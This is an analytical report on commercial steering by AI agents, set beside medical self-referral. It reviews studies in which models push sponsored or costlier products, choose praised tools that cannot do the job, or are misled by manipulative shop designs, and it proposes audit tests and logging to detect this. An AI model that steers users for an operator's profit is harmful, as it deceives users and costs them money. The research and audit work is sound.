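Agents also make plain mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper but otherwise identical to the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Telling the models to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference, and their position preferences can change between versions. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A model update could therefore distort a before-and-after test of a commission.

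### Choosing between tools

Besides shopping, agents also choose tools. To convert a file or send an email, an agent may pick a tool from a directory in which each provider writes its own description. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether sales language affects that choice. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each had to call one of two tools.

Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, such as calling it world-class or popular with developers, increased how often the models chose it by 44 and 43 percentage points. A checkable fact about the tool's performance did no better than a single superlative. When the descriptions were identical, the models favoured the tool that came first by 72 points, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool in a less rigorous early experiment.

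Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. In one case, the user had a 300 MB file, and one tool had a 5 MB file limit while the other had a 2 GB limit. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Across all tasks with a numerical limit, praise raised the error rate from 16% to 51% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 0% to 21% for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

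Wang also tested a warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners. It affected only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the promoted tool 12 percentage points less often. Listing each tool's limits in separate fields, without any sales text, worked much better, raising GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

Similar weaknesses appear in other kinds of choice. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to select academic papers, products and job candidates. The models could identify the best option, but often chose a slightly worse one that the researchers had given a marketing claim or a famous name. *Magentic Marketplace*, a study of simulated shopping, found that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. As a result, speed gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times larger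 than quality did, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026).

In Wang's experiment the providers steer the agent, and the operator gains nothing. But an operator that runs the directory could use the same methods to promote its own tool, by listing it first or describing it more favourably. The agent's instructions would contain no request to favour that tool.

Users can see when a tool fails to open their file, but it is harder to notice that a working tool was unnecessary. Wang's design could not detect unnecessary tool use, because the models had to call a tool every time. In the maths test, the model could do the work itself, but it could only recommend a service, not buy one. None of these experiments matches the PDF example, in which an agent has a task it can do alone, a paid tool and permission to spend the user's money. They also do not test whether a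 model favours services owned by the company that made it.

### Are newer models better?

Newer models have since replaced all those that Wu and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues tested. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in simulated shops designed to steer them. Each task had exactly one best product. The shops used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, costs that appear late and claims that stock is running out, but never to promote the best product. Li and colleagues then ran the same tasks without these techniques.

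Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the others. Only the presentation differed between the shops, so this comparison comes closer to measuring an excess referral rate than the flight experiment does.

Sponsored placement caused much of the drop in how often agents chose the best product. With little reasoning, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 always found the best product in one neutral shop, but its success rate fell to 63.3% when the shop added only sponsored placement. In another test, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

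Newer models resisted the techniques better. With all eight switched on and little reasoning, GPT-5 never bought the best product in that shop, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 bought it 51.7% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 reached 90%. But in a shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 with more reasoning fell from 90% success in the neutral version to none in 50 attempts, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages.

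These agents had no instruction to favour anyone and were trying to serve the user, but the shop misled them, much as a sales representative might mislead an honest doctor. Better reasoning should help with that. It is less clear that it helps when the operator asks for the steering, because a more capable model may just be better at doing what its operator wants. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning made several models promote sponsors more, and larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

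### From simulations to products

The measured rates depend heavily on how researchers judge the replies. As in the original study, Maier and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight. On the same 1,000 replies, three judge models gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early attempt, limiting the length of the judge's output produced a rate of 4.7%. Differences of 10 or 20 points between studies may therefore mean little, but differences as large as those in the payday loan test are much harder to explain this way.

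The flight test is also artificial in ways that could push the rate up or down. The model had to suggest one flight, and in half the conditions it could add nothing else, so it could not also mention the cheaper option. On a real booking site, the customer would probably see both prices. Some customers might also expect a website's assistant to promote its partners, as a shop assistant would. But a company with a commercial interest could train its model to bring in revenue instead of just adding a line to the prompt, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

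Real conversations give an agent other ways to steer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study the questions an agent asks before making a recommendation. For example, an AI travel agent that asks about legroom but never about budget could more easily justify an expensive flight. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that the choice of tools behind the scenes is a more powerful and less visible form of advertising than a suggested link. One of the few examples it found in a live product was Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which the company has reportedly phased out.

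Operators may not know whether their own agents steer users. Travel companies commonly test two versions of an assistant and keep the one that produces more bookings. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel agents for commission steering, points out that a message can raise bookings by finding the traveller a better hotel or by pushing one that pays more commission. The test can't distinguish between the two. A company that keeps choosing the version with more bookings could end up with an agent that steers users, even if nobody there asked for one.

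## Do people notice paid steering, and does disclosure protect them?

Few people notice when a chatbot steers them towards a sponsored product. In the experiments so far, telling them about the sponsorship has done little to change what they choose. Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest, because the adviser keeps both the client and the commission. It is also the most common remedy, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it.

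### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) goes beyond the flight-booking tests of what models recommend by measuring what people then do. The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, publishing their predictions before collecting data. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

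| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

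Putting sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chat. Telling the chatbot to persuade caused the large increase. If OpenAI keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, as it promises, their effect may be closer to the 26.8% seen with placement alone than to the 61.2% seen with persuasion.

Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot without labels reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias at all. The chatbots gave sponsored books longer, warmer descriptions and added caveats to the others. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, though this is only a correlation. The chatbots seldom made false claims, so a user who checked what they said about a recommended book would have found little wrong.

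The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower in the group that saw the labels and the warning. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the difference could be due to chance, though a modest benefit is still possible. The labelled group also took part two weeks after the unlabelled one. Even at the low end of the estimate, half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the label but did not connect it to the chatbot's arguments. Labelling one book also does not reveal that the chatbot has undersold the other four.

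Whether the steering harmed anyone is less clear. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as suitable as the rest. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups and by only 1.2 points in the search group. People who had seen the labels reacted as strongly as people who had not, which suggests that those who saw the labels had not taken in the warning.

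### When the steered choice is worse

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used ordinary search, and the others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT told to steer them towards more expensive products. All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the steering chatbot, at over €1 on average, and users did not notice the steering.

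The extra money did not buy clothes with better Amazon ratings, although ratings are a rough guide to quality. Part of the increase did not come from the instruction to steer, since the ordinary chatbots raised spending too. Zac and Gal explain in the online magazine ProMarket that chatbots drew attention to established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best sellers. People who used chatbots also reported less trust and found the task harder, so general distrust of a chatbot does not seem to stop it from influencing a purchase.

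Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a choice in which one option was provably worse. Each investor decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. If x is the payment per period, β a flat fee on each payment and α a percentage fee on the final sum, the payout is proportional to

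(x − β) × (1 − α)

One provider charged a fixed fee of 2 plus 9%, and the other charged a fixed fee of 6 plus 3%. For an investor who pays in 100 each period, the formula gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for the first and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for the second. The investor therefore ends up with about 2% more from the second provider, however the market moves. For an investor who pays in 45, the first provider is better.

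Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The share rose to 87.2% with a chatbot told to promote the better provider and fell to 34.4% with one told to promote the worse. The shares were almost the same, at 90.0% and 35.2%, among other investors who learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice.

Investors did not learn from this disclosure which provider would earn the bank its bonus or how large the bonus was, so they could not tell whether the advice went against their interests. A more specific notice might work better, although the labels on the books were specific and had little effect. Human advisers were less persuasive under the same disclosure. When they promoted the worse provider, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one.

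### The notice that US patients receive

Medicine has used disclosure against self-referral since January 2011. For MRI, CT and PET scans, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 added a condition to the in-office ancillary services exception, which lets doctors refer patients for many services supplied within their own practice. When making the referral, the doctor must tell the patient in writing that other suppliers offer the scan and provide a list of them, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), a notice from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Proskauer's *CMS Finalizes Written Disclosure Requirements* adds that the list must name five suppliers within 25 miles, or fewer if there are not that many.

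Disclosure takes little time. CMS estimates that these notices number about 975,000 a year and take 18,107 hours of work, or about 67 seconds each. But the required wording covers where to have the scan, not whether the patient needs it or what the doctor's practice earns from it. At best, then, it protects patients against a diverted referral but not against an unnecessary scan, since the list only helps them have that scan somewhere else.

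Most patients have time to use the list, because only about 10% of self-referred advanced scans take place on the day of the office visit (Hughes, Bhargavan and Sunshine, 2010, *Imaging Self-Referral Associated With Higher Costs And Limited Impact*). But patients may not want to spend time calling other clinics or risk offending their doctor.

No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether the notice changed where patients go or how many scans they have. GAO's figures on self-referred scans end in 2010, just before the rule took effect. Researchers could compare the change in MRI and CT use after 2011 with the change in ultrasound use, which the rule does not cover. But they would struggle to establish who received a notice. Proskauer reports that CMS dropped a plan to make doctors obtain the patient's signature and keep a copy in the medical record.

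### How disclosure can backfire

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave people worse off. They asked 147 students to take part in a game about jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a note in large type told the estimator that the adviser profited from high guesses. Cain gives the full results in a dissertation of the same name:

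| Average per jar | Same interests | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

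Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not by enough, and their guesses still rose by $1.33.

Most people undervalue a jar of coins, so inflated advice in the coin experiment could bring a guess closer to the truth. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but estimators lost money because their individual guesses were more scattered. The differences in earnings between the hidden and disclosed groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

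A second experiment avoided some of these problems. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Their suggestions averaged about $204,000 when they shared the estimator's interests, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict and $255,000 when they disclosed the conflict. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, but the effects on earnings were similar to those in the coin game.

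Advisers who admit a conflict of interest may strategically exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect from clients. For example, an adviser who expects a client to knock 20% off any suggestion can make a higher one. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and concluded that each can make advice more biased.

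Clients also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, students estimated the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. These warnings had no significant effect, and their answers still moved towards the figure.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. A patient who knows the doctor earns money from a scan may feel that refusing it means accusing the doctor or denying them income. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah and colleagues found that disclosure could reduce people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they felt to follow it. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

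Not all of this carries over to chatbots. In the book experiment, the labels hardly changed how the models argued, apart from occasional suggestions that sponsorship was a sign of quality, so there was no evidence of moral licensing in the models. The operator could still tell its agent to push harder if labels reduced sales. Social pressure is probably weaker too, because most people can turn down a chatbot's suggestion without embarrassment.

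### When disclosure helps

Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works better when advisers face sanctions or professional norms, or when clients get feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the positive results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who profits from scans may sincerely believe that the patient needs one, and the patient cannot tell how much the money has influenced that belief.

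Reputation might protect clients more than disclosure does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who compete for clients. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where there is competition. But anyone can count the coins in a jar afterwards, whereas buyers of a credence good often can't tell whether they needed it, so an adviser who oversells one puts less of their reputation at risk. Even in the original coin game, announcing the true values during the last three rounds did not noticeably help the estimators.

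### Does an informed user fare better?

Knowing what they need seems to protect people better than knowing that an adviser has a conflict of interest. Johnson and Rehavi, for example, found that mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans. *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse* (Currie, Lin and Zhang, 2010) reports similar evidence from an audit test in China. In an audit test, investigators present an adviser with matched, scripted cases that differ in one feature. Here, simulated patients described the same symptoms, but some also showed that they knew when antibiotics are appropriate. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to those patients.

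Unlike mothers who are doctors, the simulated patients differed only in what they said, so better health or insurance cannot explain the result. But the result does not show that money drove the prescriptions, since a doctor might also prescribe antibiotics to please a patient who seems to expect them. A later audit tested whether money mattered by removing the financial incentive.

Adding one sentence to a request may be enough to protect a user from a language model's paid steering. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking test on twelve models and added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

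| What the customer added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

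Asking for a table worked better than the customer-only sentence in the system prompt, which still left GPT-4o at 26%. Asking a model to act as an independent adviser was the least reliable request and had no effect on one of Google's Gemma models.

The best request, "neutral comparison", also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and much of its success may come from that rule. The rule suits a choice between two similar flights already in the conversation. It would help less with a choice between two novels, or if the agent had left the best flight out of the list.

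Asking for a comparison might not help at all with an unnecessary referral. A user who asked for a comparison of PDF converters could get an accurate table of paid services, with the cheapest at the top, even though the agent could have converted the file itself. The user would do better to ask whether the agent can do the job without a paid tool. None of these experiments tested whether an agent with a commercial instruction would answer that question honestly.

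Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. They did not try the four requests in the payday loan test, where the models suggested a lender almost every time. They argue that a person who urgently needs rent money is in no position to compare offers, and that only safety training by the model's developer would help. That is plausible, but it would be easy to test a request for options other than a loan.

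### Who would know to ask?

People get different advice from AI models partly because they word their requests differently. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, collected requests for spending and investing advice written by a representative sample of people. GPT-5.2's recommendations varied with the writer's financial literacy and experience with AI. The model also advised men and women to hold different shares of their investments in stocks, and two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what they wrote. No one paid for placement in this experiment, but it suggests that relying on users to word their requests carefully would mostly help people who already know a lot.

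Users also need a reason to ask for a neutral table, and more than three-quarters of the people who used the persuading chatbot to choose a book noticed no bias. Maier and colleagues propose teaching the habit in schools, which would cost far less than retraining every commercial chatbot. They also expect price-comparison services to limit how much a sponsored product can cost, as those services did with air fares. Both ideas seem better suited to flights and hotels than to services that users cannot judge whether they need.

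Careful users may not protect other users the way informed patients protect other patients in Johnson and Rehavi's model. A user who asks for a neutral table reveals that they are on guard, so the agent can keep steering everyone else.

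## How can an unnecessary referral be detected?

Investigators can seldom tell from a single referral whether the patient or user needed it. A needless scan produces the same kind of bill as a useful one, and a summary made with a $4 conversion looks like one made without it. Investigators therefore compare many cases, and their evidence is strongest when they can remove the referrer's profit and leave everything else unchanged.

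### Comparing referrers with and without a stake

The easiest method is to compare doctors who profit from a service with doctors who don't, as most research on scanner ownership has done. It is hard to find groups that are otherwise alike. GAO compared doctors of the same specialty and practice size, and left out radiologists, who have little opportunity to refer patients to themselves.

For AI agents, an investigator could compare operators. Suppose the investigator knew only the final figures from the earlier example: operator A, which earned a commission, referred 25% of document tasks, and operator B, which did not, referred 14%. The commission might explain the 11-point gap, but the gap might also arise because A's users upload more scanned pages or because A's model is worse at reading them. An operator whose agent reads scanned pages poorly also has more reason to sign a contract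 with a conversion service, just as a doctor who orders many medical scans has more reason to buy a scanner.

A gap like this is a reason to investigate A, but it doesn't prove steering. The comparison can also miss steering if both operators earn commissions, because both agents may then refer too many tasks at similar rates.

### Following the same referrer over time

Researchers can control for lasting differences between doctors by following each one from before the financial interest begins. GAO's study compared doctors who began to self-refer with those who never did and those who had all along. MRI referrals fell in both comparison groups, and among doctors who had self-referred all along, the average went from 47.0 in 2008 to 45.4 in 2010. A general rise in scanning therefore can't explain the new self-referrers' increase.

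An investigator could compare an operator's referral rates before and after it signs a commission deal, and set the change against operators that never had a deal and operators that had one throughout. This would require referral rates from well before the deal, as well as the dates of all changes to the model, the tools and their prices. Model updates are the main threat to the comparison because they can also change an agent's choices.

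Operators can solve this problem more easily than medical researchers can. An operator could introduce the commission, along with any instructions or rankings that come with it, for a random half of its users. A model update would affect both halves, so any remaining difference between them would be the effect of the commission. Many online companies already run such experiments to find out which version of a product sells more. But an operator that measured its own steering would have little commercial reason to publish the result.

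The end of a payment can be as informative as its start. When OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026, an outsider with daily records of ChatGPT's product results could have checked whether the shops that had paid the fee dropped in the rankings. A drop would still have been ambiguous, because those shops had also lost the convenience that OpenAI gave as its reason for ranking them higher.

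### Reviewing individual cases

Reviewers can judge whether a patient needed a scan by checking the patient's records against written criteria. The California study of injured workers used this method and found a gap between owners and other doctors. That gap is better evidence about ownership than either group's rate of unnecessary scans, because stricter criteria would raise both rates. Reviewers should not know which doctors profit, because many referrals are borderline and someone who knows that a doctor owns the scanner may judge the same scan more harshly.

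The main weakness of case review is that the referring doctor writes the record. As obstetricians lost business, they diagnosed fetal distress more often, and a reviewer who read only the charts would have seen a reason for each extra caesarean. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) explains that judging treatment from records requires assuming the diagnosis was right. The paper mostly covers low- and middle-income countries, where tests with scripted patients typically find correct diagnoses in fewer than half of visits. In one case from Nairobi, a patient had the symptoms of a heart attack. The doctor could diagnose pneumonia, prescribe antibiotics and give no aspirin, and the record would still show good care.

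Reviewers also need criteria that separate unnecessary care from other faults. MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) reports that Medicare made an estimated $56.7 billion of improper payments in the 2025 fiscal year. This total includes underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to show whether they were appropriate, so it does not measure unnecessary care. An audit of AI agents that mixed billing errors with unnecessary tool calls would be just as hard to interpret.

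A payer can review cases before or after the service. Under prior authorisation, the doctor needs the payer's approval before the scan. This can prevent a needless scan, and the refusals show which doctors make the most doubtful requests, but it also delays useful scans. Audits after payment avoid the delay but come too late to spare the patient a needless scan. In 2008, GAO urged CMS to consider checks before payment. MedPAC later recommended a compromise that would require approval only for doctors who order unusually many advanced scans. CMS had adopted neither recommendation by June 2012.

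Case review could work much better for AI agents than for doctors, because a reviewer can repeat the agent's task but can't observe what would have happened to a patient without a scan. A reviewer who has the user's PDF, the original request and the same version of the agent can rerun the job without the conversion service. If the second summary is as good and costs the user no more, the referral was unnecessary.

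The reviewer still needs to choose the criteria carefully, and might decide in advance that a paid conversion is justified only if it at least halves the number of misread words. One rerun isn't enough, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Some tasks can't be repeated, for instance if the agent has already sent an email or bought a ticket. Operators also retire old models, so the reviewer may no longer have access to the one that made the decision.

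Paid calls could also require a form of prior authorisation, in which a separate program first checks whether the agent tried to do the work itself and what went wrong. This would help only if someone other than the operator controlled the program, or at least inspected its decisions. For a $4 purchase, the check would also have to be very cheap. Checking only a random sample, or only the agents with the highest referral rates, would keep the cost down.

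### Scripted patients

Audit tests do not rely on the doctor's records. Researchers send in testers who pose as patients, and the doctors do not know which patients are testers. Kwan and colleagues point out that the researchers know the right treatment because they designed the illness. Every doctor sees the same case, so one doctor cannot be prescribing more than another because of sicker patients.

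Detecting unnecessary treatment can take a lot of preparation, as a test of 180 Swiss dentists shows. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) needed someone with very slight tooth decay who was willing to see all 180. They sent more than 6,000 emails and placed an advertisement, received 49 replies, and chose a man in his twenties. Four independent dentists agreed that he needed no filling, only a check-up a year later. He took the same X-ray to every appointment so that each dentist had the same information.

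The 50 dentists who recommended fillings gave an average estimate of 535 Swiss francs, about $550. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they chose 13 different teeth. If they had simply been more cautious than the official guidelines, they would probably have agreed more about which teeth to fill.

Dentists with empty appointment books recommended fillings more often. Each extra day of waiting for an appointment lowered the chance of a needless recommendation by more than one percentage point. This fits a financial motive, since a dentist with free hours can earn more by using them for treatment. But waiting times were not random, and a less skilled dentist may have both fewer patients and worse judgement. *Overdiagnosis of dental caries in South Korea*, a more recent study with undercover patients, also found that many practices diagnosed decay too readily. Practices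 with more dentists diagnosed less of it.

The Swiss test measured how often dentists recommended unnecessary work, but not how many of those recommendations were due to money, because every dentist stood to gain from a filling. Some needless treatment has other causes. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an audit in India in which 70% of providers gave unnecessary treatment, with high rates in both public and private care.

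### Switching off the doctor's profit

In an audit test reported in *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) sent scripted patients to Chinese hospital doctors, who could earn money from medicines that their patients bought at the hospital pharmacy. Some of the scripted patients signalled that they would buy any medicine elsewhere, which removed the doctor's financial incentive to prescribe while keeping the illness the same.

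The main rival explanation was that doctors prescribe antibiotics because patients ask for them or because doctors believe patients want them. Currie, Lin and Meng varied the visits to separate the effect of patient demand from that of profit, and added further versions to rule out other explanations. They concluded that the overuse came largely from doctors rather than from patients pressing for antibiotics.

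The extra versions were necessary because a doctor may infer that a patient who plans to buy medicine elsewhere is careful with money, distrusts the hospital or knows a lot about medicine. In the earlier Chinese audit, a display of knowledge alone cut the prescription rate from 64% to 39%, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. If researchers simply compared patients who buy at the hospital with patients who buy elsewhere, they could mistake part of that effect for the effect of the financial incentive.

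Lu (2014) dealt with this problem by varying two things at once in Beijing hospitals. The same testers appeared at random as insured or uninsured, and doctors learned at random that the patient would buy the drugs at the hospital or somewhere else. Gottschalk and colleagues report that doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when the doctors profited. If doctors had simply thought that insured patients could afford better medicine, they would have prescribed it wherever the patient planned to buy it.

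Audit tests have limits. Kwan and colleagues note that researchers have validated scripted patients only for single visits, not for the repeated visits that a chronic illness requires. Scripted patients can't fake a broken leg or a pregnancy, and they describe their symptoms more clearly than many real patients do, so doctors may perform better with them. Gottschalk and colleagues could not ethically test whether dentists withhold necessary work, because their patient would have had to go without treatment.

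### Building the test for an agent

An investigator could run the same kind of test on an AI agent by following these steps.

1. Collect tasks that resemble what users ask for, such as 1,000 documents to convert and summarise. Some should be clean files that the agent can read, and others should be crooked scans that need the paid service. Without the scans, an agent that never used a paid tool would get a perfect score.
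2. Run every task with no paid tools available, several times each. Graders who don't know the purpose of the test then judge whether the results are good enough. This shows which tasks the agent can finish unaided.
3. Run every task again with the paid tools available, once with a commission and once without. The model, prices and tool descriptions must be the same in both conditions.
4. Shuffle which of several similar tools pays the commission, and the order in which they appear. Otherwise the agent's opinion of a brand, or its habit of choosing the first tool on the list, could look like steering.
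5. Start each run in a fresh session, and record what the agent buys as well as what it tells the user.

Switching the commission on and off is the hardest part, because the commission influences the agent only through what the operator does to earn it, such as adding an instruction, moving a tool up the list or rewarding sales during training. An investigator who only deletes a sentence about sponsors from the instructions may leave the rest of the steering in place. If the operator cooperates, the investigator could run the real product with and without all the changes made to earn the commission.

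An outsider could borrow the method used in China by having a tester tell the agent, "My employer already has an account with a conversion service, so I'll use that if I need one." The operator would then gain nothing from a referral. But like the Chinese patients' signal, this sentence also tells the agent that the user has another option. Another group of testers could mention an employer's account that still earns the operator a commission. If the agent refers these testers more often than those whose accounts earn the operator nothing, the commission is a more likely explanation.

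Once the investigator has prepared the tasks, repeating them costs far less than sending a patient to another dentist.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent refers 320 of the 1,000 tasks to a paid tool when the operator earns a commission, and 200 when it doesn't. These figures are invented. The excess referral rate is

32% − 20% = 12 percentage points

Some of this difference could be due to chance. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one test to another, is

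√(0.32 × 0.68 / 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0194

or 1.94 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 12, from about 8 to 16 points. The commission therefore clearly has an effect, but its size is uncertain. To halve the width of the interval, the investigator would need four times as many tasks.

The 12 points amount to 37.5% (12 / 32) of the referrals that earned a commission, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 46%. On average, then, more than a third of the paid referrals would not have happened without the commission.

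The investigator knows that the agent made 320 referrals with the commission and would have made 200 without it, but can't tell which 120 were extra. Comparing one run of a task with the commission to one without it doesn't show whether that task's referral was extra, because the agent may refer a task on one run and not on the next for no commercial reason. Even if 100 repeats showed that the commission raised the referral rate for one PDF from 20% to 60%, the investigator could say only that about two-thirds of its paid referrals were extra.

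The 120 is also a net figure. The commission might have caused 130 referrals and prevented 10, perhaps because the agent avoided a tool with a prominent sponsor label.

Extra referrals are not always unnecessary, and unnecessary ones are not always due to money. The runs without paid tools help to separate the two. Suppose they showed that the agent could finish 700 of the tasks unaided:

| Type of task | Tasks | Referred with commission | Referred without commission |
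|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can finish unaided | 700 | 130 | 30 |
| Agent needs the paid tool | 300 | 190 | 170 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 320 | 200 |

With the commission, 130 of the 320 referrals, or 41%, were unnecessary, and the investigator can identify which tasks these were. Without it, 30 referrals were still unnecessary, so the agent sometimes pays for help it doesn't need even when nobody profits. In the second row, the commission led to 20 more referrals of tasks that needed the tool. Those users were probably better off, because the agent would otherwise have given them a poor result.

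A regulator could use these figures to limit an operator's excess referral rate or to order changes to the agent. They would be less useful to a user who wanted $4 back, who would need a review of the individual task. That review could show that the conversion was unnecessary, but not that the commission caused it.

### The missing mark on Medicare's bills

Researchers can't compare referrals with and without a financial interest unless they can tell them apart. Medicare's bills had no mark for self-referral, so GAO inferred it, but only for scans in doctors' offices and independent testing centres. These made up 23% of Medicare's 30 million advanced scans in 2010.

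In 2012, GAO recommended that CMS add a self-referral flag to the claim form for doctors to complete when billing for a scan. The US health department, which oversees CMS, disagreed. CMS argued that the flag would be complex to administer and that doctors might fill it in inaccurately. GAO still thinks the flag is probably the easiest and cheapest way to identify self-referred scans, but as of February 2024 the department had no plans to act on the recommendation.

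GAO asked for the same flag for pathology services, and the department again refused. GAO also asked for one for prostate radiotherapy. CMS objected that a flag would not reduce overuse and might have unintended consequences. GAO accepted that it would not directly reduce overuse, but wanted it so that CMS could monitor the effects of self-referral. CMS refused again in January 2025, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

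CMS's concern about accuracy is reasonable, because the doctors with the most to hide would be filling out the form themselves. But Medicare could check their answers against tax and ownership records, and a doctor who gave a false answer would have left evidence of it. Without a flag, each researcher has to reconstruct the financial ties independently.

### What an agent's log would need

AI operators could record financial interests from the start, because software can log every step an agent takes, but a list of purchases would not be enough.

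| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every task, including those the agent did itself | To calculate what share of tasks the agent refers |
| The model version, its instructions and the tools available, in order | To repeat the task under the same conditions |
| Any attempt to do the work unaided, and the result | To judge whether the paid tool was necessary |
| The tool the agent chose, its price and who paid | To work out what the referral cost |
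| What the operator would earn from each available tool | To tell whether a more profitable tool displaced a better one |

The last row has to cover tools the agent did not choose. If the log recorded only the $1 the operator earned from the conversion service, an auditor could not tell whether a rival tool would have paid the operator $2 or nothing.

The operator's payment system should supply these amounts, because the agent may not know them. The total price isn't enough. Medicare, for example, pays separately for performing a scan and for interpreting it. In 2010, performing the scan accounted for 79% of the payment for one common type of CT, so a doctor who owned the machine could collect most of the money even if someone else interpreted the scan.

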